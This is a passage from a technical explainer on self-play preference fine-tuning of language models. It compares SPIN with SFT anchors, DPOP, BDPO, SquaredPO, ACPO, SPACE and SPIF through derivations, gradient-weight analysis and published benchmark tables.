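| 2w | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 3w | +2 | +3 | −1 |

The SFT term also makes the generated response more likely, because the two gradients overlap. Above 2w, it raises the generated response more than the target, so the margin shrinks.

The right γ changes during a round because w does. With λ = 0.1, w starts at 0.05 and falls below 0.001 by the time the margin reaches 5. An anchor with γ = 0.05 is therefore as strong as the pairwise term at the start of the round and about 75 times stronger at a margin of 5. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) makes the same observation about ordinary DPO. At the common settings λ = 0.1 and γ = 1, the SFT term contributes at least ten times as much to the preferred response's gradient as the DPO term.

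That comparison assumes an SFT loss summed over the whole response. Many implementations divide it by the number of tokens, so a nominal weight of 1 on a 200-token target equals γ = 0.005 here. The pairwise term is then ten times stronger at the start of a round, and the anchor overtakes it only at a margin of about 2.9. In TRL, setting `loss_type=["sigmoid", "sft"]` and `loss_weights=[1.0, 1.0]` combines the losses, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes. Before copying a weight from a paper, it helps to check how the paper's code and one's own normalise for length.

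### The anchor's effect over several rounds

An SFT term can also stop the growing overshoot that exact SPIN rounds produce at a small λ. The following derivation extends the earlier recursion and holds for small errors, a flexible model and unlimited data. Let e_t again be the error in log-probability, up to a constant for each prompt. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}e_t+\frac{\lambda^2}{2}(e_{t+1}-e_t)+\gamma e_{t+1}=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad e_{t+1}=\frac{\lambda^2-\lambda}{\lambda^2+2\gamma}\,e_t$$

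Without an anchor, the factor is 1 − 1/λ, as before. For λ below 1/2, the errors shrink if γ is greater than λ/2 − λ², which is 0.04 at λ = 0.1. The following are the probabilities of A after each exact round at λ = 0.1 in the two-response case, where the data contain A 60% of the time.

| γ | Start | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.983 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | Almost 1 |
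| 0.05 | 0.500 | 0.681 | 0.533 | 0.654 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.609 | 0.599 | 0.600 |

With γ = 0.05 the model still overshoots, but by about a fifth less each time. With γ = 0.5 it nearly matches the data after one round, mainly because the SFT term now determines most of the result. In practice, training rounds stop well short of the minimum, so a smaller weight may be enough.

### Iterative reasoning preference optimization

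In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) ran the main early test of an SFT term in repeated preference training. They had Llama-2-70B-Chat write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 GSM8K problems and paired solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that did not. They trained on these pairs with the DPO loss plus a length-normalised SFT loss on the correct solution, then used the new model to write the next round's solutions. As in SPIN, the reference was the previous round's model. They tried SFT weights of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 and chose 1, with λ at 0.1.

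Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 55.6% to 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% over four rounds. The team tested the effect of the SFT term by training on the first round's pairs with and without it. They repeated the comparison on science questions (ARC-Challenge) and competition mathematics (MATH).

| First-round training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on correct solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
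| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with the SFT term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

On GSM8K, the log-likelihood of the correct solutions fell under plain DPO, especially when SFT came first, and rose when the SFT term was added. On the other two tasks, it barely rose under plain DPO and rose clearly with the term. The GSM8K margin grew in every case, so the drop could not be detected from the margin alone. Running SFT before preference training did not have the same effect as including an SFT term during it.

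The combined loss raised the probability of the correct solutions and lowered that of the incorrect ones. SFT alone raised the probability of the incorrect solutions almost as much as that of the correct ones, as the overlap between gradients would suggest. The term's effect therefore didn't come merely from adding SFT either.

Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to SPIN. The ablation covers only the first round, so it doesn't measure whether the SFT term prevents probability losses from adding up over later rounds. The model also wrote most of the preferred solutions itself, so they started with fairly high probabilities. SPIN's targets come from a different source, and Pang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the SFT term is necessary for such responses.

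### When the anchor helps less

A fall in likelihood does not always hurt performance. *AIPO* (2024), another study of iterative preference training, found that its modified DPO loss lowered the log-likelihoods of both responses while the model's performance improved. It still added a length-normalised SFT term, on the grounds that rapid changes in the model's output may be unstable.

In the refusal experiment in *Unintentional Unalignment*, adding an SFT term prevented the drop in refusal rates. Training without the term on only the 5% of pairs whose responses were least similar raised refusal rates more than adding the term did. The SFT term counteracts the interference between similar responses but doesn't remove the pairs that cause it from the data.

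An anchor also protects only the text it covers. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on questions about financial filings with a length-normalised DPO loss and an SFT term of weight 0.5. Over eight runs, the average log-likelihood of the preferred responses ended within 0.1 nats per token of its starting point, and the fall in the dispreferred ones accounted for more than 96% of the margin. Performance nevertheless dropped by 30 percentage points on a task outside the preference data that required the model to answer with one of five labels, though it hardly changed on another that involved extracting fields from a filing. A flat target reward therefore did not guarantee that the model kept its other abilities. Yuan ran no control without the SFT term, so the term may have reduced the damage, had no effect on it or contributed to it.

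### DPO-Positive

An SFT term keeps pushing the target up even when its likelihood is already rising. DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, acts only when the target falls below the reference model's likelihood. With r for the implicit reward and κ for the strength of the penalty, its loss on one pair is

$$L_{\text{DPOP}}=-\log\sigma\Big(r(y)-r(y')-\kappa\max\big(0,\,-r(y)\big)\Big)$$

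While the target's reward is positive, this is the DPO loss. Once the reward turns negative, the expression inside σ becomes (1 + κ)r(y) − r(y'), which multiplies the target's term in the gradient by 1 + κ. In the two-parameter example, the target then changes by ηw(κ − 1), so it recovers for any κ above 1.

However, because the penalty is inside σ, its gradient fades with the rest when the generated response becomes unlikely enough. At the end of the Phi-3 run, for example, the average rewards were −20.43 for the target and −59.79 for the generated response. For a pair with these rewards and κ = 1, the expression inside σ is still 18.9, so the loss is almost zero and almost no gradient pulls the target back up. With κ = 2, the expression is −1.5 and the loss is 1.70, so the penalty has a strong effect. The penalty therefore sets no fixed limit on the target's reward, which can still fall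 roughly 1/(1 + κ) as far as the generated response's.

Cho and colleagues raise a related objection, that the DPOP loss still reaches its minimum when the generated response's probability goes to zero, even if the target's probability hasn't risen. In their toy task with four prompts, DPOP kept the preferred response's probability from falling but left it almost unchanged for one prompt. When they trained Qwen-0.5B for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback, plain DPO lowered the likelihood of both responses. DPOP raised the likelihood of the preferred response and kept the model close to its reference, while the SFT term pushed that response's probability towards 1 and moved the model far from its reference.

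They propose a different constraint called Bounded-DPO (BDPO), which replaces the dispreferred response's probability in the loss with a mixture:

$$p_{\text{mix}}(y'\mid x)=\mu\,p_\theta(y'\mid x)+(1-\mu)\,p_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)$$

The mixture can never fall below (1 − μ) times the reference probability, so lowering the probability of y' can reduce the loss by only a limited amount. For a single pair, if training starts at the reference model and never raises the loss, the preferred response keeps at least a fraction 1 − μ of its initial probability. At μ = 0.5, its log-probability can fall by at most 0.69 nats. This guarantee does not hold for each pair in a large dataset, because the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises.

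The scores below are for Qwen2.5 models on IFEval and GSM8K.

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| BDPO, μ = 0.5 | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Each score comes from one training run, and the DPOP runs use Cho and colleagues' own implementation. DPOP ranks above the SFT term in some columns and below it in others, so the table gives no clear reason to prefer either.

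### The sinking floor

SPIN replaces the reference model after every round, so DPOP's floor drops by whatever probability the target has already lost. The earlier three-round example, in which the target's log-likelihood starts at −120 and λ is 0.1, gives the shortfall that a DPOP penalty would multiply by κ.

| Round | Target log-likelihood at end | Shortfall from the previous round's model | Shortfall from the initial model |
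|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −128 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | −133 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 2 | −136 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

With the usual reference, the penalty returns to zero at the start of each round, even though the target hasn't regained the probability it lost. BDPO has the same weakness. Even if its single-pair guarantee held throughout, a target could lose half its probability in each round and be left with a sixteenth of its starting probability after four rounds.

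The remedy is to keep the initial model as the reference for the penalty while the margin continues to use the previous round's model. This needs no third model in memory. The targets never change, so a trainer can score each one once before the first round and store a single number for it. The floor in the DPOP penalty then becomes that stored log-likelihood:

$$\text{penalty}=\kappa\lambda\max\big(0,\;\log p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big)$$

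If the initial model is kept as the reference, a target that gains 10 nats in the first round can lose all 10 in the second before the penalty starts. Setting the floor at the highest log-likelihood the target has had at the end of any round would preserve the gain. It would also preserve any memorisation, so a trainer should check that held-out targets have improved too before raising the floor.

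A plain SFT term has no floor to sink. Subtracting a reference log-likelihood from it would change the loss by a constant and leave the gradient as it was. A trainer can combine this property with DPOP's threshold by moving the penalty outside σ:

$$\gamma\max\big(0,\;\log p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big)$$

This variant acts as an SFT term for targets below their initial likelihood and has no effect on the rest. Unlike DPOP's penalty, it doesn't weaken when the margin is large. Both this variant and the fixed floor follow from the formulas but still need testing in SPIN.

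### Displacement-resistant divergences

Another way to hold up the target is to change how the loss measures distance from the reference model. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, replace DPO's KL penalty with a more general divergence built from a function f, which changes the implicit reward from λ log t to λf'(t), where t is the ratio of a response's current probability to its reference probability. They give two conditions on f:

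- The slope f'(t) must go to −∞ as t approaches zero. Given that this limit exists, the condition determines exactly which functions still lead to a loss of the DPO type.
- The minimum of f must lie at t = 1 or above. They call such functions displacement-resistant.

The second condition comes from a weakness in the derivation of DPO, which gives the same training loss even if the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. Suppose some response outside the dataset has a reward r̂ at least as high as the reward r(y) of every response y in the dataset. Let t be y's probability divided by its probability under the reference model, and let λ be the weight of the penalty. At the optimum, moving a little probability from y to the outside response brings no gain, so λf'(t) = r(y) − r̂ ≤ 0. For KL, f(t) = t log t and f'(t) = log t + 1, so t is at most 1/e. Each response in the dataset, preferred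 or not, therefore loses at least 1 nat of log-probability relative to the reference model.

Moving the minimum of f to t = 1 removes this forced loss but not every loss, because t still falls below 1 if r̂ is strictly higher than r(y). Pipano and colleagues therefore prove their condition necessary but not sufficient.

Their method, SquaredPO, uses f(t) = (log t)²/2, which gives an implicit reward of λ(log t)/t. The table compares this reward with DPO's at λ = 0.1.

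| Change in log-likelihood | DPO reward | SquaredPO reward |
|---|---|---|
| −4 nats | −0.40 | −21.84 |
| −2 nats | −0.20 | −1.48 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 nat | +0.10 | +0.037 |
| +2 nats | +0.20 | +0.027 |

The penalty grows steeply as the target loses probability. If the target's probability stays the same, a 4-nat drop in the generated response's log-probability already produces a margin of about 22, so training soon stops lowering the generated response's probability and the target's along with it.

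Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four epochs on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Preferred responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO, and the most extreme falls disappeared. Of the preferred responses whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.63% lost probability again in every later epoch under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the starting model's in 51.8% of comparisons after one epoch and 34.7% after four. It preferred the SquaredPO model's summaries in 50.8% and 51.0%, so SquaredPO prevented the decline but didn't improve the summaries much.

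The last two rows of the table are a concern for SPIN, whose targets may need to gain tens of nats. The SquaredPO reward peaks when the target has gained 1 nat and declines after that, so the loss discourages further gains and would support about 1 nat per round. The ratio t also depends on the reference model, so the level at which the loss resists a drop in the target's probability sinks between rounds, as DPOP's floor does.

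### ACPO's asymmetric constraint

*ACPO* reduces the push on the dispreferred response and leaves the preferred response's term intact. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{ACPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(y)-\hat\alpha\,r(y')\big),\qquad \hat\alpha=\text{clamp}\!\left(\frac{r(y)-\delta(|y|+|y'|)}{r(y')},\,0,\,1\right)$$

where |y| is a response's length in tokens and δ, set to 0.1, fixes the target margin per token. The optimiser treats α̂ as a constant. When the margin is below its length-based target and r(y') is negative, α̂ is 1 and the loss equals DPO's. Above the target, α̂ shrinks, and so does the dispreferred response's share of the gradient. In the two-parameter example, the preferred response changes by ηw(1 − 2α̂) and stops falling once α̂ drops to 0.5. In the experiments, the team kept α̂ between 0.3 and 0.95.

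The experiments used InternVL3 vision-language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and about 320,000 proprietary preference pairs. The preferred response's reward ended near +2 under DPO and +10 under ACPO, while the dispreferred response's ended near −25 and −20. With λ at 0.1, the preferred responses gained an average of about 20 nats of log-probability under DPO and 100 under ACPO. DPO's late decline therefore reversed part of an earlier gain but did not push the preferred responses below their starting probability. On POPE, a test of whether a model reports objects that are absent from an image, the 14B model scored 88.48 before training, 86.89 after DPO and 89.22 after ACPO.

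The formula suggests that the method has a smaller effect on long text. When α̂ is strictly between its limits, the expression inside σ equals the target margin. For two responses of 150 tokens each, that margin is 30 and the gradient's weight is already only about 10⁻¹³ of λ, so reducing one side of the gradient makes little difference. The method may have had most of its effect on the multiple-choice and text-recognition examples in the training data, where responses can be short and the target margin low. Applying it to SPIN's chat responses would probably require a much smaller δ.

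### The costs of a strong anchor

If γ is much larger than w, self-play becomes SFT with a small correction. Each round then repeats the kind of further SFT that lowered the benchmark average in Chen and colleagues' comparison. The useful range can be narrow. Cho and colleagues mapped the loss for a preferred response with a reference probability of 0.4 and a dispreferred one with 0.1. SFT weights of 0.01 and 0.1 left the loss much like DPO's, a weight of 1 gave the intended behaviour, and a weight of 10 pulled the model far from its reference.

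An anchor also makes memorisation more likely, because on every pass it adds more direct training on the targets' exact wording. The target reward on training data will then rise almost automatically, so measuring the reward on held-out targets is even more important.

The anchor can also raise the probability of generated responses that resemble the targets, as the first table in this section shows. If the model has repeated a target's opening and then made an error, raising the whole response works against the margin. If it has written an equally good answer in other words, the increase is useful because it counters the SPIN loss, which should not be pushing that answer down. *FormulaSPIN* (Xie, 2026) describes the second case for spreadsheet formulas, where SUM(A1:A5) may be the target in one example and a penalised response in another. Xie runs each generated formula and gives pairs with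 equivalent results at most a quarter of the usual weight. Lowering w makes any given γ relatively stronger on these pairs, which interfere most.

### Using an anchor in SPIN

No published study appears to make a controlled comparison of SPIN with and without an SFT term or a DPOP penalty. The zephyr-spin-nll run, whose targets gained probability, may have used an SFT term but has no matched control. FormulaSPIN keeps a loss that depends only on the margin. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (Alami, Abubaker and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty for moving away from the initial model, which restrains changes to all responses without singling out the target. The case for anchoring SPIN's targets is therefore an inference from the shared form of the losses and from experiments on other kinds of pairs.

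An SFT term is the easiest anchor to try first, because it needs no stored reference and existing libraries support it. At λ = 0.1, γ = 0.05 matches the pairwise weight at the start of a round. With a length-normalised loss, the equivalent weight is about 10 for 200-token targets. Pang and colleagues tried much lower weights, so a sweep should start below 10 and increase only if the probability of held-out targets keeps falling.

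A useful test would run at least three rounds with γ at zero and at two or three positive values, all from the same starting model and with the same prompts. It should also include an SFT-only run of the same number of steps. If the anchored model matches the SFT-only run on both held-out target likelihood and sampled responses, the generated responses are adding nothing and γ is probably too high. If the likelihood of held-out targets holds steady while generated responses lose probability, the anchor is supporting the targets without replacing self-play.

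## Scoring target and generated responses separately

SPACE and SPIF need no anchor because they drop the margin and give each response its own loss. A fall in the target's likelihood raises the loss, even if the generated response's likelihood falls further.

### SPACE as classification

Wang and colleagues built SPACE on noise contrastive estimation, a statistical technique that learns a distribution by training a classifier to tell real data from artificial noise. SPACE treats the target responses as the real data and the generated responses as the noise.

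Imagine a pool that holds μ generated responses for every target. If the targets came from the current model and the generated responses from the previous round's model, Bayes' theorem would give the probability that a response y from the pool is a target:

$$P(\text{target}\mid x,y)=\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_\theta(y\mid x)+\mu\,p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)}=\frac{1}{1+\mu e^{-\rho(y)}},\qquad \rho(y)=\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)}$$

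The log-ratio ρ is the change in log-likelihood since the start of the round, or the implicit reward with λ = 1. The language model therefore acts as its own classifier. Training makes it label the actual targets and generated responses as accurately as possible, by minimising

$$L_{\text{SPACE}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\big(1+\mu e^{-\rho(y)}\big)+\mu\log\big(1+\mu^{-1}e^{\rho(y')}\big)\Big]$$

This loss needs the same four log-likelihoods as SPIN, so switching between them takes only a few lines of code. With μ = 1, the loss starts each round at 1.386. If the log-ratios of the target and generated responses both then fall by 5, the SPIN loss does not change, but the SPACE loss rises to 5.01. Lowering only the generated response's probability can remove at most half of the initial loss, and removing the rest requires raising the target's probability.

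Wang and colleagues prove two theorems about this loss. One is that the loss is minimized at p_data. The proof adds a term that does not depend on θ, which turns the loss into an average KL divergence between the label probabilities of the ideal classifier and those of the model's classifier. That average is zero only if the two classifiers agree on every response, which requires the model to match the data.

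The other theorem states that a model that already matches the data will still match it after the next round. Its proof repeats the error of treating identical distributions as identical responses, but the result still follows from the theorem about the minimum. That theorem places the minimum at p_data for any previous model that gave every response some probability.

Both theorems assume unlimited data, a flexible enough model and training that reaches the minimum. Under the same assumptions, SPIN also matches the data after one round if λ is 1. The theorems therefore show that SPACE avoids the overshoot that SPIN has at λ = 0.1, but they don't show that avoiding it requires separate losses.

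### Comparing the gradient weights

One step of SPACE on one pair changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,(w_y\,g-w_{y'}\,g'),\qquad w_y=\frac{\mu}{\mu+e^{\rho(y)}},\qquad w_{y'}=\frac{\mu\,e^{\rho(y')}}{\mu+e^{\rho(y')}}$$

where g and g' are again the gradients of the two log-likelihoods. SPIN has the same formula with one shared weight, λσ(−margin). Suppose that the target has lost 2 nats since the start of the round, the generated response has lost 5, and μ is 1. SPACE then gives the target's upward push a weight of 0.88 and the generated response's downward push a weight of 0.007. For SPIN with λ = 0.1, the margin is 0.3, so both pushes have a weight of 0.043.

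| Change in target | Change in generated | SPACE weight, target | SPACE weight, generated | SPIN weight, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| −2 nats | −5 nats | 0.88 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| +5 nats | −5 nats | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.027 |
| −204 nats | −598 nats | 1.00 | Almost 0 | About 10⁻¹⁸ |

The last row uses the average changes at the end of the published Phi-3 run. SPIN has almost no gradient left for such a pair, even though the target's probability has collapsed. SPACE would push that probability up at full strength and leave the generated response alone. This should also reduce the squeezing effect, which comes from pushing down responses that are already very unlikely.

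The weights also correct for stale samples. Averaged over all responses, the gradient of the SPACE loss is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{SPACE}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_x\sum_y\frac{\mu}{\mu+e^{\rho(y)}}\,\big(p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)-p_\theta(y\mid x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

This is the form that Wang and colleagues derive in their appendix. Their main text prints p_θt, the previous model, in place of p_θ. The difference matters because with p_θ, the gradient vanishes as soon as the current model matches the data. The factor e^ρ(y') makes this possible by weighting each generated response roughly as if the current model had written it. If the model has already made a response 148 times less likely, that response counts for about 148 times less. In the earlier one-parameter example, SPACE's push would be zero when the model matched the targets, whereas SPIN's unweighted push was as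 large there as at the start of the round.

As μ grows, the SPACE gradient approaches the SFT gradient, because the first factor in the formula approaches 1 and the part with p_θ then averages to zero. At the start of a round, the factor is μ/(1 + μ) for every response. With μ = 1, the expected first step is therefore an SFT step at half the learning rate, compared with a twentieth for SPIN at λ = 0.1.

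Shared parameters can still lower the target's log-likelihood, which falls whenever w_y' g·g' is greater than w_y|g|². The two weights start out equal, so this condition is the same as SPIN's at the beginning of a round. In the two-parameter example, with g = (1, 0) and g' = (2, 1), suppose the gradients stay constant and the steps are small. Under SPACE, the target loses about 0.23 nats before the weights have moved far enough apart, then recovers and rises past its starting point. Under SPIN with λ = 0.1, it has lost 25 nats by the time the margin reaches 5, and it keeps falling. Other pairs in the batch can also lower a target's log-likelihood under SPACE, since each target's weight protects it only against its own generated response.

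### Benchmark results for SPACE

Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B for five rounds on 50,000 prompts from UltraChat200k. They compared SPACE with SPIN and with self-play versions of SimPO and IPO. IPO pulls the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed value, which limits how far the gap grows but does not correct a fall in both log-ratios together. The table gives averages over ten benchmarks.

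| Model | Method | Start | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | SPACE | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |
| Mistral-7B | Self-play IPO | 48.42 | 48.54 | 48.13 | 48.24 | 48.45 | 48.42 |
| Mistral-7B | Self-play SimPO | 48.42 | 49.11 | 49.33 | 48.83 | 48.52 | 49.36 |
| Zephyr-7B | SPACE | 44.88 | 47.42 | 48.06 | 48.46 | 48.69 | 49.00 |
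| Zephyr-7B | Self-play IPO | 44.88 | 46.22 | 46.70 | 44.62 | 45.03 | 44.76 |
| Zephyr-7B | Self-play SimPO | 44.88 | 45.54 | 45.80 | 45.30 | 45.22 | 44.76 |

Of these methods, only SPACE raised the average score in every round on both models. On Mistral-7B, GSM8K rose from 37.68 to 46.02 and IFEval from 23.63 to 35.90. These two benchmarks and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, account for about three quarters of the total gain. Scores on MMLU and GPQA, which test knowledge, changed by less than a point.

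SPACE's lead over SPIN depends heavily on the model. When comparing each method's best round, SPACE led by 3.1 points on Mistral-7B but only 0.75 on Zephyr-7B. In round 2 on Zephyr-7B, it led by 0.21 points.

The final average score for self-play SimPO on Mistral-7B looks doubtful because it depends on a jump from 30.01 to 39.40 in a single round on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. No other method's score there moved by more than about two points. If 39.40 is a misprint for 29.40, the average is 48.36 and the method did decline after round 1, as Wang and colleagues describe. Self-play IPO on Zephyr-7B is a clearer example of instability, since its GSM8K score dropped from 32.26 to 16.72 between rounds 1 and 2.

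Wang and colleagues also report that two rounds of SPACE on 50,000 targets gave Mistral-7B a higher average score than SFT on 200,000. Duplicating those 200,000 examples improved the SFT result only slightly. The comparison measures how efficiently each method uses human-quality data, but it does not equalise computing time, because SPACE also had to generate 100,000 responses.

### More generated responses per target

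The ratio μ sets how many generated responses SPACE uses for each target. Wang and colleagues tried three values of μ on Mistral-7B with the same 50,000 targets. The hours are for one round on eight H100 processors.

| μ | Average, round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Generation | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 0.83 h | 3.20 h |
| 3 | 51.25 | 51.80 | 51.83 | 4.50 h | 6.80 h |
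| 7 | 51.06 | 51.67 | 51.75 | 6.20 h | 12.23 h |

The larger ratios help in the first round, but the advantage disappears by round 2. They also take much longer. Two rounds with μ = 1 take about 8 hours and reach 51.48, while one round with μ = 3 takes over 11 hours and reaches 51.25. New responses from an updated model seem to help more than extra responses from the old one.

The averages hide a trade-off between skills. In the first round, raising μ from 1 to 7 increased the IFEval score from 26.96 to 36.93. But in the second round, the GSM8K score was 45.55 with μ = 1 and about 41.4 with both larger values. A trainer who cares mainly about mathematics would have little reason to use a higher ratio.

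### The target's reward under SPACE

Wang and colleagues plotted the training rewards for the first three rounds on Mistral-7B. The target's reward, which fell under SPIN, rose in round 0 and then fluctuated around zero in rounds 1 and 2. Since the reward resets each round, the targets roughly kept the probability they had gained in round 0. The generated response's reward fell in every round.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model found a good distribution in the first round and then explored nearby ones. That would fit the theorem, since one exact round of SPACE is enough to match the data distribution. But if the model had matched it, later rounds should not have kept lowering the scores of the generated responses. Either the model still differed from the data, or it was memorising which of the fixed responses were targets and which were generated. Only the rewards of held-out targets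 would distinguish these explanations.

The average benchmark score rose by another 1.65 points during rounds 1 and 2, even though the target's reward stayed flat and the training targets became no more likely on average. A flat reward in later rounds is therefore not a reason to stop SPACE early if benchmark scores are still improving.

### A related loss in TRL

*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) applies the same idea to ordinary preference training in a method called NCA. It compares NCA with InfoNCA, which is derived from a similar classification problem but, like DPO, adjusts only relative rewards. The paper reports that NCA prevents the preferred response's likelihood from falling and that this helps most with mathematics and code.

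TRL includes a version for pairs, which users select with `loss_type="nca_pair"`. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives its loss as

$$L_{\text{NCA}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(y)\big)-\tfrac12\log\sigma\big(-r(y)\big)-\tfrac12\log\sigma\big(-r(y')\big)$$

The middle term pushes the preferred response down, which SPACE never does to a target. This downward push balances the upward push when r(y) reaches log 2, or about 0.69. If a trainer used this loss on SPIN's pairs with λ = 0.1, it would push each target's log-probability up until it had gained about 7 nats in a round, and down beyond that point. With the guide's example value of 0.01, the limit would be 69 nats.

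### SPIF and fixed reward values

*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* derives SPIF from adversarial imitation learning. In this framework, a reward function is trained to score an expert's behaviour above a learner's, and the learner is trained to earn more reward. In self-play, the expert is the dataset of target responses and the learner is the language model. A penalty on the reward function determines which measure of distance between the targets and the model's responses training minimises.

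Under this view, SPIN with a linear loss minimises the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. SPIN with the logistic loss minimises a KL divergence. Neither version limits the size of the reward. SPIF adds a penalty on the average squared reward, so the reward function maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(y)-r(y')\big]-\frac{c}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(y)^2+r(y')^2\big]$$

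Completing the square turns r(y) − (c/2)r(y)² into −(c/2)(r(y) − 1/c)² plus a constant, and the same works for r(y'). Substituting the implicit reward for r gives a loss with two squared terms:

$$L_{\text{SPIF}}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y)-r_{\max})^2\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y')-r_{\min})^2\big],\qquad r_{\max}=\tfrac1c,\quad r_{\min}=-\tfrac1c$$

The loss pulls the target's reward towards r_max and the generated response's towards r_min. The same text can occur as a target and as a generated response, in which case its ideal reward lies between the two values:

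$$r^*(x,y)=\frac1c\cdot\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)-p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)+p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)}$$

A response equally likely under both distributions gets a reward of zero, and every ideal reward is between −1/c and 1/c. The paper's bound on the distance from equilibrium grows with the square of the largest possible reward, so it is tighter for a bounded reward.

### What the published settings do

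In the experiments, c was 2 and λ was 0.001, so the two fixed values are +0.5 and −0.5. Dividing by λ converts these rewards to changes in log-likelihood of +500 and −500 nats. A target with a log-likelihood of −120 can gain at most 120 nats, because no probability exceeds 1. The fixed values therefore act less as levels to reach than as nearly constant pressure to raise or lower the log-likelihood.

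SPIF's squared losses also weight the target and the generated response almost equally. In the earlier example, with changes of −2 and −5 nats, the weights are 0.000502 for the target and 0.000495 for the generated response. The table compares how far the target falls before recovering in the two-parameter example, under the same assumptions as earlier.

| Loss | Largest fall in the target's log-likelihood |
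|---|---|
| SPIN, λ = 0.1 | No limit |
| SPACE, μ = 1 | 0.23 nats |
| SPIF, squared losses only | 55 nats |
| SPIF with its extra penalty, applied to raw log-ratios | 0.11 nats |

The extra penalty in the last row keeps the model close to the previous round's model. It is ζ/2 times the average squared log-ratio over both kinds of response, with ζ = 0.001. In the paper's practical formula, the penalty applies to the raw log-ratio and outweighs the squared losses, so a response that occurs only as a target settles at a gain of about 1 nat. The paper's general formula has a further factor of λ², which would make the penalty negligible.

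Small errors shrink over several rounds under one reading and grow under the other. An exact round multiplies a small model error by about 0.5 if the penalty applies to raw log-ratios, and by about −249 if the penalty is negligible. An ablation on Qwen3-4B suggests the penalty did have an effect. Removing it lowered the average score after three rounds from 66.67 to 66.04, mostly because the score on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, fell by 1.87 points. Anyone implementing SPIF should check this coefficient before copying the published settings.

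The settings also explain much of the difference in the paper's plots. SPIF's rewards are far smaller than SPIN's, but multiplying the log-ratios by 0.001 instead of 0.1 makes them 100 times smaller even if the model has moved just as far. SPIF's gradient norm stayed between about 10 and 100, whereas SPIN's began near 10⁴, and the starting weights of 0.0005 for SPIF and 0.05 for SPIN account for a hundredfold difference at the start. The steadiness of SPIF's norm is more informative, since its weights don't vanish when the model separates the pairs easily. The paper's discussion of the reward curves covers their size and the separation between the two groups, but does not establish that the target's own reward rose.

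### Benchmark results for SPIF

The SPIF experiments used 50,000 UltraChat examples and ran for three rounds of three epochs each. The table gives scores after the last round. The averages, calculated as before, cover four benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning.

| Model and benchmark | Start | SFT | SPIN | SPACE | SPIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, average of four | 63.24 | 64.88 | 64.78 | 65.70 | 66.67 |
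| Mistral-7B, average of four | 63.16 | 64.30 | 64.47 | 64.81 | 65.53 |
| Qwen3-14B, average of four | 72.91 | 73.29 | 73.35 | 73.62 | 74.02 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 84.91 | 85.67 | 86.31 | 87.24 | 88.55 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 33.36 | 36.94 | 39.13 | 39.52 | 40.44 |

The three self-play methods rank in the same order in every row, but the gaps are small. SPIF's average is 0.4 to 1.0 points higher than SPACE's, and SPACE's is 0.3 to 0.9 points higher than SPIN's. On Qwen3-14B, the largest model compared, SPIF scores only 0.7 points above SFT. The tables also omit any measure of variation across the five random seeds.

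SPIF may also have benefited from tuning. The paper tested c at 0.5, 2 and 8 on the same four benchmarks as in the main comparison, and 2 did best, while SPIN ran with the settings its developers recommend. An extended run of SPIF on Qwen3-4B levelled off after the third of six rounds, which the paper attributes to the limits of imitating a fixed dataset.

### SPPO and numerical targets from a judge

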